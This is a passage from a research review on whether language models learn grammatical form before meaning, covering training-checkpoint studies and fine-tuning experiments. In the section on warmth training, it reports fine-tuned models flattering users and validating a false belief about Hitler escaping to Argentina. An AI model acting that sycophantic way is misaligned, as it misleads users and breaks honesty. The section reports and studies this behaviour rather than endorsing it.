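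Some evidence comes from natural language. Jin and Rinard cite Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that models arrange colour words in a way that matches how people perceive colours. Text evidently carries some information even about things a model can't see. The match again concerns how colours relate to one another, and does not show that a model could pick out a red object.

### Do form and content use separate parts of a model?

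A model that learns both grammar and facts could process them with the same parts or with different ones. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared five formal tasks with five functional ones in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and one functional task was to name the capital of France.

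For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections inside the model that could account for most of its performance on the task. They first ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and on an altered version, "The key on the cabinet". Then they reran the original sentence, replacing the signals on all connections outside the proposed circuit with those from the altered version. If the model still preferred "are" as the next word, the circuit contained most of what the task needed.

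Hanna and colleagues measured this with a score called faithfulness. Suppose the model's preference for the plural verb is 0.9 on the original sentence and −0.9 on the altered one. If the preference is 0.63 when only the circuit gets the original signals, the faithfulness is (0.63 + 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.9) = 85%. They estimated how much each connection mattered and added the most important ones until the circuit's faithfulness reached at least 85%. The circuits averaged between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections, depending on the task.

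To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the total number of distinct connections across both. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 would score 20/180, or 0.11. They also tested whether a circuit for one task could do another. The table shows the median results.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
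| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlap between circuits gives little support to the idea of a separate language system like the one in the human brain, because circuits for two formal tasks had only slightly more in common than circuits for a formal and a functional task. The faithfulness results fit the idea better. Circuits did somewhat better on other tasks of the same kind than on tasks of the other kind, and the difference was clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with individual neurons. Still, a typical circuit for one formal task recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task.

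Even a clean separation would not have shown whether models learn meaning. One of the formal tasks is to complete "Roses are a type of" with "flower", which requires knowing something about what "rose" means. A model could complete "France, whose capital," with "Paris" only because "Paris" often appears near those words.

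## Do models learn form before meaning?

On the tests researchers have used, models mostly learn form before meaning. They write grammatical sentences after a tiny part of their training but take much longer to do well on most tests of content. However, scores on at least one test of meaning level off about as early as scores on grammar tests, and the tests models do well on only later are often harder or depend on facts that text rarely mentions. The order alone therefore doesn't show that models learn form more readily because it is form.

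Jin and Rinard's programming language had almost no grammar to learn, so studies of models trained on ordinary text are more informative.

### How do researchers date an ability?

A few developers publish checkpoints of their models. The best known series are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. To find when a model gains an ability, researchers give the same test to successive checkpoints and note when the score passes a threshold. They usually express that point as the number of tokens the model had trained on.

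The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely we can tell when a model learned an ability. If the model fails a test after 5 billion training tokens and passes at the next checkpoint, after 13 billion, it learned the ability somewhere in between. The estimate also depends on the pass mark, since the same test will seem to show earlier learning with a pass mark of 60% than with one of 80%.

A skill can also appear late in training because of the test's format. A model might use "running" correctly in a story long before it can answer a quiz that gives it "run" and asks for the "-ing" form.

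### Simple patterns come first

Early in training, models rely on the simplest statistics of their text, such as how common each word is, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) looked for this bias in the Pythia models by measuring their loss on two kinds of nonsense text.

The first kind of text consists of tokens drawn at random according to how often each one occurs in the training text. It has about the right number of "the"s but no word order. In the second kind, each token depends on the one before it, so "the" often comes after "of", as in real text, but longer stretches make no sense.

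The loss on both kinds fell steeply, reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, and then rose again. Those steps correspond to roughly 130 million to 540 million tokens, less than 0.2% of Pythia's training. The low point came first for the text based on single tokens, which suggests that the models learned word frequencies before word pairs. The later rise suggests that they had moved on to longer patterns, because a model that uses more of the context will give a random next word a lower probability. (In the larger models the loss eventually fell once more, apparently because they had learned to adapt to the nonsense as they read it.)

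In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to more complex patterns. They trained a model to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles, then tested it on artificial copies of the articles that kept only the interactions among a limited number of tokens. An interaction among three tokens is a pattern that can't be found by looking at any two of them. For example, in "The film was not good, so I felt", "not" and "good" together make "disappointed" likely, although "good" alone would make it less likely.

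For the first 20 or so passes through the training text, the model improved at about the same rate on all the copies. After about 60 passes, it had stopped improving on the simpler copies but was still improving on the most complex one.

Some simple patterns involve meaning, though. A model that learns to predict "Tower" after "Eiffel" has learned a little about the world. Grammar, on the other hand, can link words that are far apart, such as "keys" and "are" in "The keys on the old wooden cabinet are missing". A model with a simplicity bias would learn "Eiffel Tower" before it learned to handle that verb, and would learn form before meaning only where the form is simpler.

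### When do good grammar and correct answers appear?

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, identified when in training a model starts to write well-formed prose. They used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 1 billion tokens to the end of its main training at about 4 trillion. At each checkpoint, the model continued ten short openings, such as "Once upon" and "Alice was", five times each. A second model, trained on sentences people had labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, then scored every sentence.

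The scores jumped between 5 billion and 13 billion tokens, so the model was writing acceptable sentences after about 0.3% of its main training. Its results on GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test knowledge and reasoning, improved later. But the scoring model rated each sentence separately, so a text whose sentences contradicted each other could still have received full marks.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also tested the checkpoints on BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs mentioned earlier. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests one phenomenon. One pair contrasts "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" with "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The model's score rose most sharply at around 10 billion tokens, about when its prose became acceptable.

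*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compared BLiMP with a test of whether a model can track what somebody believes. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study without him seeing. The model must complete "Ed thinks the keys are in the". The right answer is "hall", because Ed falsely believes they are still there. In a matching story, he watches her move them, so the answer is "study". Other versions end with "Ed goes to get the keys from the", which has the same answers but doesn't mention what Ed thinks.

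The test has 192 items based on 12 such stories. The researchers searched OLMo 2's published training data and found no sign of the items, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

OLMo 2 7B passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion, or 12 times as many, before its score on the belief test stayed above chance. The pass mark for beliefs was also lower, since a model that guesses would get 50% on either test. (Elsewhere in the paper, Kouwenhoven and colleagues put the two dates at 0.05% and 12.5% of training and describe the second as 25 times later. Those percentages imply a factor of 250, so the token counts are probably a better guide.)

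"Above chance" overstates what the model had learned. The table shows accuracy at the end of pretraining for four sizes of OLMo 2.

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

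When the question used "goes to get", the 7B model nearly always named the place where the keys really were, whether or not Ed had seen them move, so it scored perfectly on true beliefs and almost zero on false ones. Over the whole test it got 57% right, but on the false-belief items it got 30%. The 300-billion-token mark therefore seems to be when the model began to score slightly above chance on the two kinds of item combined, though it never mastered false beliefs.

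The 13B model had the opposite problem when the question used "thinks". It usually named the place where the keys had started, even when Ed had watched Seana move them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people use the word. We tend to say "Ed thinks" when Ed may be wrong and "Ed knows" when he is right, so a model could learn to treat "thinks" as a sign of a mistake.

They tested this on a fine-tuned version of the 7B model. They calculated the difference between its hidden states on "thinks" and "goes to get" questions, then added that difference to its hidden states while it processed a "goes to get" question. Its accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as it would if the word "thinks" itself were causing the answers. The model had learned something true about what "thinks" implies, but it relied too heavily on that and not enough on the story.

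### The "let alone" test

Grammar and false beliefs are very different things to learn, so a closer comparison would test the form and the meaning of the same phrase. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tests both for four similar expressions, "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind".

"I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that a huge rock is harder to lift than a tiny one. To test whether a model has learned this, the researchers compared the probabilities of two sentences that might come next:

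- E: "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one."
- H: "Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one."

A model could prefer E without having learned anything about "let alone", simply because tiny rocks are easier to lift. Scivetti and colleagues therefore measured the same preference after a control sentence, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which doesn't compare the two rocks. The preference after each sentence is a difference between two logarithms:

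Δ(let alone) = ln P(E | let alone) − ln P(H | let alone)

Δ(or) = ln P(E | or) − ln P(H | or)

The model gets an item right if Δ(let alone) is greater than Δ(or), so a model that ignores the phrase should have an accuracy of about 50%.

Suppose a model makes E six times as probable as H after "or" and nine times as probable after "let alone". Then Δ(or) is ln 6 = 1.79 and Δ(let alone) is ln 9 = 2.20. The model gets a point because "let alone" raises the preference for E by 0.41. A second model that makes E nine times as probable after "or" but only eight times as probable after "let alone" gets no point, although it gives the true sentence a much higher probability both times.

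The subtraction removes whatever the two situations have in common. Let w be the part of the preference that comes from knowing about rocks, or from "easier" being a more common word than "harder". Let c be the part that comes from "let alone". The preference is w after "or" and w + c after "let alone", so the difference is c.

This works only if w is the same both times. "Let alone" might make the model rely more on its general knowledge, perhaps because the phrase signals that a comparison matters. That would make w larger, and the model would get points without having learned what the phrase means.

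Scivetti and colleagues also used sentences that conflict with common sense, which help rule out the possibility that "let alone" only makes a model rely more on general knowledge. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies, absurdly, that the tiny rock is harder to lift. A model that has learned the phrase should give the absurd follow-up more probability after "let alone" than after "or", even if the sensible one remains more probable overall. If the phrase only made the model rely more on general knowledge, the absurd follow-up would become less probable. The largest model whose training they traced, Pythia 12B, did well on both kinds of sentence, though somewhat better on the sensible ones. Two smaller models depended more on common sense, especially early in training.

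The test of form used sentences that are ungrammatical with "let alone" but acceptable with "and". For example, "I could lift a tiny rock, and a huge one" is fine, but "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is not, because "let alone" normally needs a negative before it.

The researchers tested 36 finished models. Even very small ones did well on form, but most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on meaning. A few with around 400 million scored above 90% on both. The researchers also tested Pythia 12B at 19 points during training, and its accuracy on form peaked well before its accuracy on meaning.

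This is some of the best evidence that form comes first, because the phrase is equally common in both tests. But every use of "let alone" in a text shows its grammar, while only a reader who can already tell which of the two things is harder can learn much about its meaning. The researchers found some support for this, as Pythia's gains on the meaning test tended to coincide with gains in its knowledge of physical relations, measured by the world-knowledge test EWoK.

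The form tests may also be easier to pass. One of the ungrammatical sentences contains "let alone I couldn't lift", and a model could reject it just because "I" rarely follows "let alone". Scivetti and colleagues caution that the two sets of tests differ in kind and don't prove that models learn form and meaning separately.

None of the models trained on about as much text as a person encounters beat chance on the meaning tests. Their training text may have contained too few examples. In Pythia's training text, "let alone" occurs about once every 350,000 tokens, so 100 million tokens of similar text would contain it fewer than 300 times. The models' size may also matter. When the researchers analysed model size and the amount of training text together, only size had a significant effect.

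### Do word endings settle before word meanings?

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models prefer the right form of a word. For example, "books." should be more probable than "book." after "I love". The test includes the full stop because "book" without it could be the start of "book clubs".

In Pythia, the preference for correct word forms began to grow before 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. Its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, didn't settle until after 100 billion. In the newer OLMo 3, the preference levelled off between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, and the embeddings settled at about 2 trillion. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models become competent in word structure before meaning.

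The results for word endings are useful, but the embeddings are poor evidence about meaning. The researchers measured the similarity between a word's embedding at each checkpoint and its embedding at the final one. This similarity has to be highest at the end of training, whether or not the model has learned what the word means. An embedding also contains grammatical information, such as whether a noun is plural, so it could keep changing for reasons unrelated to meaning.

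The timing is another reason to doubt the measure. Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens and OLMo 3 on 5.9 trillion, yet the embeddings in both settled about a third of the way through training. OLMo 3 is unlikely to have needed 20 times as much text to learn what common words mean. Training usually changes a model less and less as it goes on, and the measure may mostly reflect this slowdown.

### When do models learn facts?

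Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 160 well-known facts. They used 40 checkpoints from between about 20 billion and 840 billion training tokens, and the finished model. One prompt was "The headquarters of Zillow are in the city of". An answer counted as correct if the model gave its first token the highest probability.

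The researchers divided the facts into two groups, one mainly about places, such as capitals and landmarks, and the other about people's names, such as the director of *The Godfather*. Accuracy first reached 80% at about 105 billion tokens for places and about 293 billion for names.

One kind of fact took nearly three times as much training as another. Hakimi and colleagues think this is because the training text mentions many more prominent people than prominent places, which gives the model more wrong names to choose from. The place group also includes some questions with very few plausible answers, such as which sport Roger Federer plays.

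These dates are not directly comparable with the 25 billion tokens that OLMo 2 needed for BLiMP, because the tests set very different standards. BLiMP only requires the model to give one sentence a higher probability than another, while the test of facts requires the right token to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. By about the thirteenth checkpoint, the right name was among the model's ten most likely answers much more often than it ranked first. A test that only required the right director to be more probable than one wrong director would probably have given an earlier date.

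Hakimi and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. During training, the number that contributed to sentences in general rose from 94 to 233, while the number that contributed only to particular answers rose from 11 to 99, a proportionally faster increase. This fits the idea that models learn general skills before specific facts, but those general skills aren't necessarily grammatical.

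### What is the order across many tasks?

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They tested ten models on 91 short tasks during the models' first trillion tokens of training. Of these, 53 were simple tasks, such as converting a word to uppercase or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING".

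All the models learned copying first, and they also learned simple coreference (working out who or what a word refers to) early. They then learned to change between capital and small letters, followed by word endings, and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They learned multistep arithmetic and complex reasoning late. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

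Much of this fits the claim that form comes first, since the models learned word endings before translation. Coreference is an exception, because working out who "she" is usually depends on what a passage says, yet the models could do simple cases before they could turn "run" into "running". Another possible explanation for the order is that models learn to use answers already in the prompt, as in copying and coreference, before they learn to recall answers from training, as in translation.

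Liu and colleagues found the order consistent only when they used a fixed pass mark, such as 80%. When they instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the order varied much more between models. With that method, a weak model that never gets above 20% could "learn" a task at 16%, while a strong one might have to reach 76%. A fixed pass mark avoids this problem but, by definition, makes difficult tasks appear to be learned late.

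Simple skills did not always come before the tasks built from them, either. In 22 of 76 cases, a model passed a combined task before it passed the test for at least one of the component skills. In three of these, it passed the combined task before both component tests, and all three involved picking out the first letter of a word. This is odd if the tests measure the skills themselves, and suggests that the format of the question affects when models pass some of the tests.

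### Does the order show that models favour form?

A model's training text contains far more examples of grammar than of any one fact. Suppose one token in 20 is a verb that has to agree with its subject, and one in 100 million states a particular fact. After 25 billion tokens, the model has seen 1.25 billion examples of agreement but only 250 of the fact. It would probably learn agreement first even if it learned equally well from both kinds of example.

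Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's results in other languages support this explanation, because they show that form also comes late when examples are rare. OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, learned French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly than English grammar.

A model may also pass a test late because the test is hard. In the first false-belief tests, in the 1980s, none of the three- and four-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Most three-year-olds can speak in sentences, and failing the test doesn't show that they don't know what those sentences mean. The long delay in OLMo 2 is similarly weak evidence that it had learned no meaning by 25 billion tokens.

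The clearest evidence against a general rule that models learn form before meaning comes from COMPS, a set of questions about the properties of things, such as whether a robin can fly. In Scivetti and colleagues' study, Pythia 12B's scores on COMPS levelled off early, as its BLiMP scores did, and well before it did better than chance on the meaning of "let alone". Such properties are part of what nouns mean, so the model seems to have learned at least some meaning at about the same time as grammar. Scores can level off without being very high, though, so the early plateau doesn't show that the model had learned these properties thoroughly.

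None of these studies compared a grammatical rule with a fact that is equally common in the training text and equally easy for people, which would be the fairest test. Researchers could invent a rule and a fact, add them to the training text the same number of times, and test each with two-choice questions. If models still learned the rule from fewer examples, differences in exposure or difficulty would be less likely to explain the advantage.

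If models learn form before meaning mainly because they get more practice with form, they should also learn the grammar of different dialects at different times. OLMo 2 wrote acceptable English by 13 billion training tokens, but the researchers didn't test African American Vernacular English. That dialect's grammar is presumably much rarer in the training text, so a model could learn many common facts before it learns what "done" means in "He done ask the school".

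## Does fine-tuning change style more readily than knowledge?

Fine-tuning gives researchers another way to test the surface-first claim. A pretrained model has already learned a lot about language and the world. Researchers can train it further on a small set of new examples they choose, then measure how much its style and its knowledge have changed.

If models learn form more readily than meaning, fine-tuning should change style after fewer examples than it needs to teach new facts. But style could also change sooner because a pretrained model has already processed text in many styles. Fine-tuning may only need to make one of them more likely, whereas the model has to learn a new fact from scratch.

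### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by fine-tuning smaller models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online.

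Crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The table shows how LLaMA's style changed.

| Measure | Before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
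| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely an imitator could match ChatGPT. The imitator had fully acquired the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, but its use of lists kept increasing long after that, so even style did not change all at once.

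Fine-tuning did not improve the models' factual accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, LLaMA 7B fell from 17% to 10% and LLaMA 13B from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The imitation model's answer was laid out like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the researchers judged it completely inaccurate.

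The fall on Natural Questions may overstate how much knowledge the models lost. An answer scores only if it exactly matches the reference, so a model that had learned to reply in chatty sentences could lose marks for correct answers. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests.

Training on about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test raised the scores to 22% and 27%. ChatGPT wrote these pairs to resemble a few sample questions, and they probably covered few of the facts in the test, so much of the gain may have come from learning how to answer rather than from new knowledge. The study shows that a model can acquire ChatGPT's style without acquiring its knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that imitation made the models forget facts.

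### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a general explanation called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns a pretrained model into a helpful assistant, teaches it which formats to use when it talks to people.

If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took most from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the rest themselves, keeping the topics varied and the style of the answers uniform.

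People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answers as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against an earlier OpenAI model, DaVinci003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample dialogues greatly improved LIMA's longer conversations.

These results show that a few good examples can produce an assistant people like. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because raters chose the answer they preferred and did not systematically check facts. They also don't rule out that more training could add knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that success with superficial methods does not establish how much of alignment is superficial.

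### Does later training improve reasoning?

A 2024 study by Raghavendra and colleagues challenges the hypothesis. According to *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), the study found that improvements in format and style levelled off after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. This supports the idea that style changes quickly, but contradicts the idea that fine-tuning changes little else.

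The comparison may be uneven because format is easy to get completely right. A model that always puts its final answer in the requested place can't improve its format score, but it may still be unable to solve many problems.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* reports a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a small model. A little fine-tuning on examples taught the model the required form. Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers, then improved its reasoning. The paper suggests that larger models may need even less training on form, but does not test this.

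Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *EvoLM* (2025) cites one study in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviour from pretraining and another that questions whether it produces fundamentally new reasoning.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts before training and 90 times in 100 afterwards. A supporter of the hypothesis could say that the model already had the ability and training only made it more reliable. A critic could say that a method that works 1% of the time hardly counts as an ability. Both accept the scores, so their disagreement is about what counts as an ability.

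*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes much of the dispute to vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Supporters of the hypothesis also cite different evidence, with some pointing to how few examples a model needs, others to how few parameters have to change, and others to how much a good prompt can do without any training. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces something.

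### Can a change of style make answers less accurate?

The superficial alignment hypothesis suggests that developers can change a model's style without affecting its content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by training five models (Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o) to sound warmer.

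The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They checked 50 of the rewrites. They then fine-tuned each model on the warmer replies and compared it with the original model on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the study covered more than 400,000 responses.

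Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. By task, the rise ranged from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions, since no task's average rose that much on the plain questions.)

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, though the user's mood has no bearing on the right answer. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. For example, one user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and said they thought he had. The original model corrected them, but the warm model answered that many people believe he did and claimed that declassified documents supported the idea.

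Fine-tuning a model on any style can damage it, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning or rewriting alone probably did not cause the warm models' errors. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only to 6.99 points.

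The warm models had probably not lost much knowledge. Four of the five did about as well as before on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, though Llama 8B lost 8.6 points. All five did about as well as before on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model may therefore still be able to pick the right answer in an exam but fail to give it in conversation. Researchers could test this directly by asking the warm models the same medical questions both as exam questions and in conversation.

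The study shows that training aimed at style can change what a model says. But warmth isn't purely a matter of style. Ibrahim and colleagues' definition includes validating language, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may also learn to validate their beliefs. A more neutral change, such as using more lists, might not have this effect.

Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, also tended to lower its accuracy, though less consistently. The effect is therefore not specific to fine-tuning, and could come from human writing, where kindness is associated with avoiding disagreement.

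### What happens when a model learns new facts?

Gudibande and colleagues had warned that training a model on answers outside its existing knowledge might teach it to guess. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S.

The researchers first had to find out what the model knew. They asked it each question, such as where a town is or who founded a company, ten times, each time with a different set of example questions and answers. Each time, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 16 more at random, which made 170 answers per question. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. By this standard, the model didn't know the answers to 36% of the questions.

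The researchers then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and it learned the unknown ones much more slowly. The model did best on separate questions after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples.

By then, training on the unknown facts had reduced accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts got 37.5% of the test questions right at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period.

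Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with an equation fitted to all the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. Suppose half the training examples are known and half unknown. A model that has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones has k = 0.5 and u = 0, which gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, u is 0.5 and accuracy drops to 36.4%. The real scores for this mixture were higher but fell by about the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

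The equation can't separate the effect of unknown facts from that of long training, because the model learned most of those facts late in training. But when the researchers removed the unknown examples in a further experiment, long training did little damage.

It is less clear why learning new facts makes a model less accurate about old ones. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), other researchers found that newly learned answers also became more probable in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned that a town is in Minnesota might be more likely to answer "Minnesota" to other questions.

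Gekhman and colleagues found that changing the answers to the unknown examples to "I don't know" avoided much of the harm. At the early stopping point, the model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the questions, it answered about 36% correctly and about 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on the real answers.

The study used one model and compared new facts with ones the model already knew, not facts with style. The model needs less training to produce a known answer reliably, which is expected because that answer already has a fairly high probability.

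The results also count against a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. A model trained on facts it had sometimes got right scored 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for one trained on facts it had always got right. The format was the same, so the choice of facts must have affected how well the model used what it already knew.

### Are facts harder to learn than style?

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, compared style and facts more directly. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in one of ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic or melancholic, using 500 to 700 sample exchanges for each. Another model then tried to match ten replies to the ten tones and got 96.3% right. (The paper says that guessing would give 30%, but one match in ten, or 10%, is what we would expect by chance.)

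They also trained the model on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, a period its original training data didn't cover. One question was what heat index was recorded in Iba, in the Philippines, on 28 April that year. The model answered only 11% of such questions correctly.

These results may overstate how much easier style is to learn than knowledge, because the comparison favored style in three ways. Each of the 500 to 700 exchanges demonstrated the tone, while an article might mention the heat index once in 30,000 characters. The model also had to learn only one tone at a time but hundreds of facts. Finally, the test of tone resembled the training examples, while the test of facts used questions even though the model had been trained on articles.

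To separate these differences, Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 models and ran six kinds of test on each, for a total of roughly 4,000 experiments. They used about 10,000 characters of training text per fact and varied the number of facts, the kind of facts and how the text presented them.

| What they varied | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Format of the training text | Question-and-answer pairs worked much better than articles for most tests |
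| Number of facts, from 20 to 4,000 | Accuracy fell as the number rose, even with proportionally more training text |
| Kind of fact | Numbers were harder than categories, and emotional facts were at least as easy as categories |
| Subject of the fact | Facts about a character the model had to play were not significantly easier than facts about real things |
| Kind of test | Models were poor at using new facts in multistep reasoning, even when they could state them directly |

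Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is no basic divide between teaching a model facts and teaching it a style. They illustrate this by moving from style to fact in small steps. A model could learn to write in British English, then to write as if it were British, then to act as an England footballer at the World Cup, and finally to act as if England had won, which amounts to learning a fact.

The experiments support this conclusion only in part. The facts about characters were no easier to learn, but they included numbers and categories, such as how many miles of trail a park ranger knows, so this result doesn't show that style is no easier to learn. The emotional facts, some of which described how a character should sound, were the closest to style and among the easiest to learn. The training sets were also small, and the researchers used a method that leaves a model's original parameters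 unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Longer training or another method might give different results.

In ordinary use, changing a model's style takes less data than adding knowledge. A few hundred examples can change its tone, while adding many facts takes far more text and can make the model less accurate on facts it had already learned. But the style has usually appeared in the model's earlier training data, and every fine-tuning example demonstrates it. Fine-tuning is therefore only limited evidence for the surface-first claim because, as in the pretraining studies, the models were not trained equally on form and content.

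## Which tests separate fluency from accurate content?

An ordinary benchmark score doesn't show whether a model misread a question or didn't know the answer. To find out, researchers can change a question's wording without changing its meaning, change its meaning while keeping its form, or write questions in which form and meaning point to different answers. They can also compare how well a model writes in a language with how well it judges sentences in that language.

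### Same meaning, different wording

Parallel dialect items, such as "How much money is John missing" and "How much money John be missin'", keep the meaning fixed. Accuracy usually falls on the dialect version, but that version also has new wording and is harder to predict. Either difference could lower accuracy even if the model has no trouble with the dialect itself.

A paraphrase in standard English, such as "How much more does John need?", controls for the effect of new wording. Benchmark questions are often public, so a model may have seen the original in training, and any rewording could then lower its accuracy. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned three OLMo 2 models to complete facts in sentences with fixed wording. The 7-billion-parameter model got 92% right with the wording it was trained on and 75% with a paraphrase. Accuracy fell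 by 40 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 10 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. An ordinary chatbot would probably lose less, since these models had just been trained on one wording. Still, a tester who had rewritten the same sentences in a dialect could have found a similar fall and attributed it to the dialect.

To control for unpredictable text, a tester can add noise that leaves the text understandable, as in "John has aplied fro help form the shcool". In Yang's noise experiment, noise raised the entropy of the models' next-token predictions by an average of 0.22 nats over the clean questions, while African American Vernacular English (AAVE) raised it by 0.29 nats. The models were therefore about as uncertain in both cases, but AAVE lowered accuracy more.

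One of Yang's methods deletes characters at random, which can turn $300 into $30, so a stricter control would leave numbers and names unchanged. She also didn't test a paraphrase in standard English, so rewording alone could explain part of the drop she found. The invented scores below show why a tester needs both controls.

| Version of the questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
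| Original | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Paraphrase in standard English | 79% | 73% | 79% |
| Original with noise | 78% | 78% | 72% |
| Dialect | 72% | 72% | 72% |

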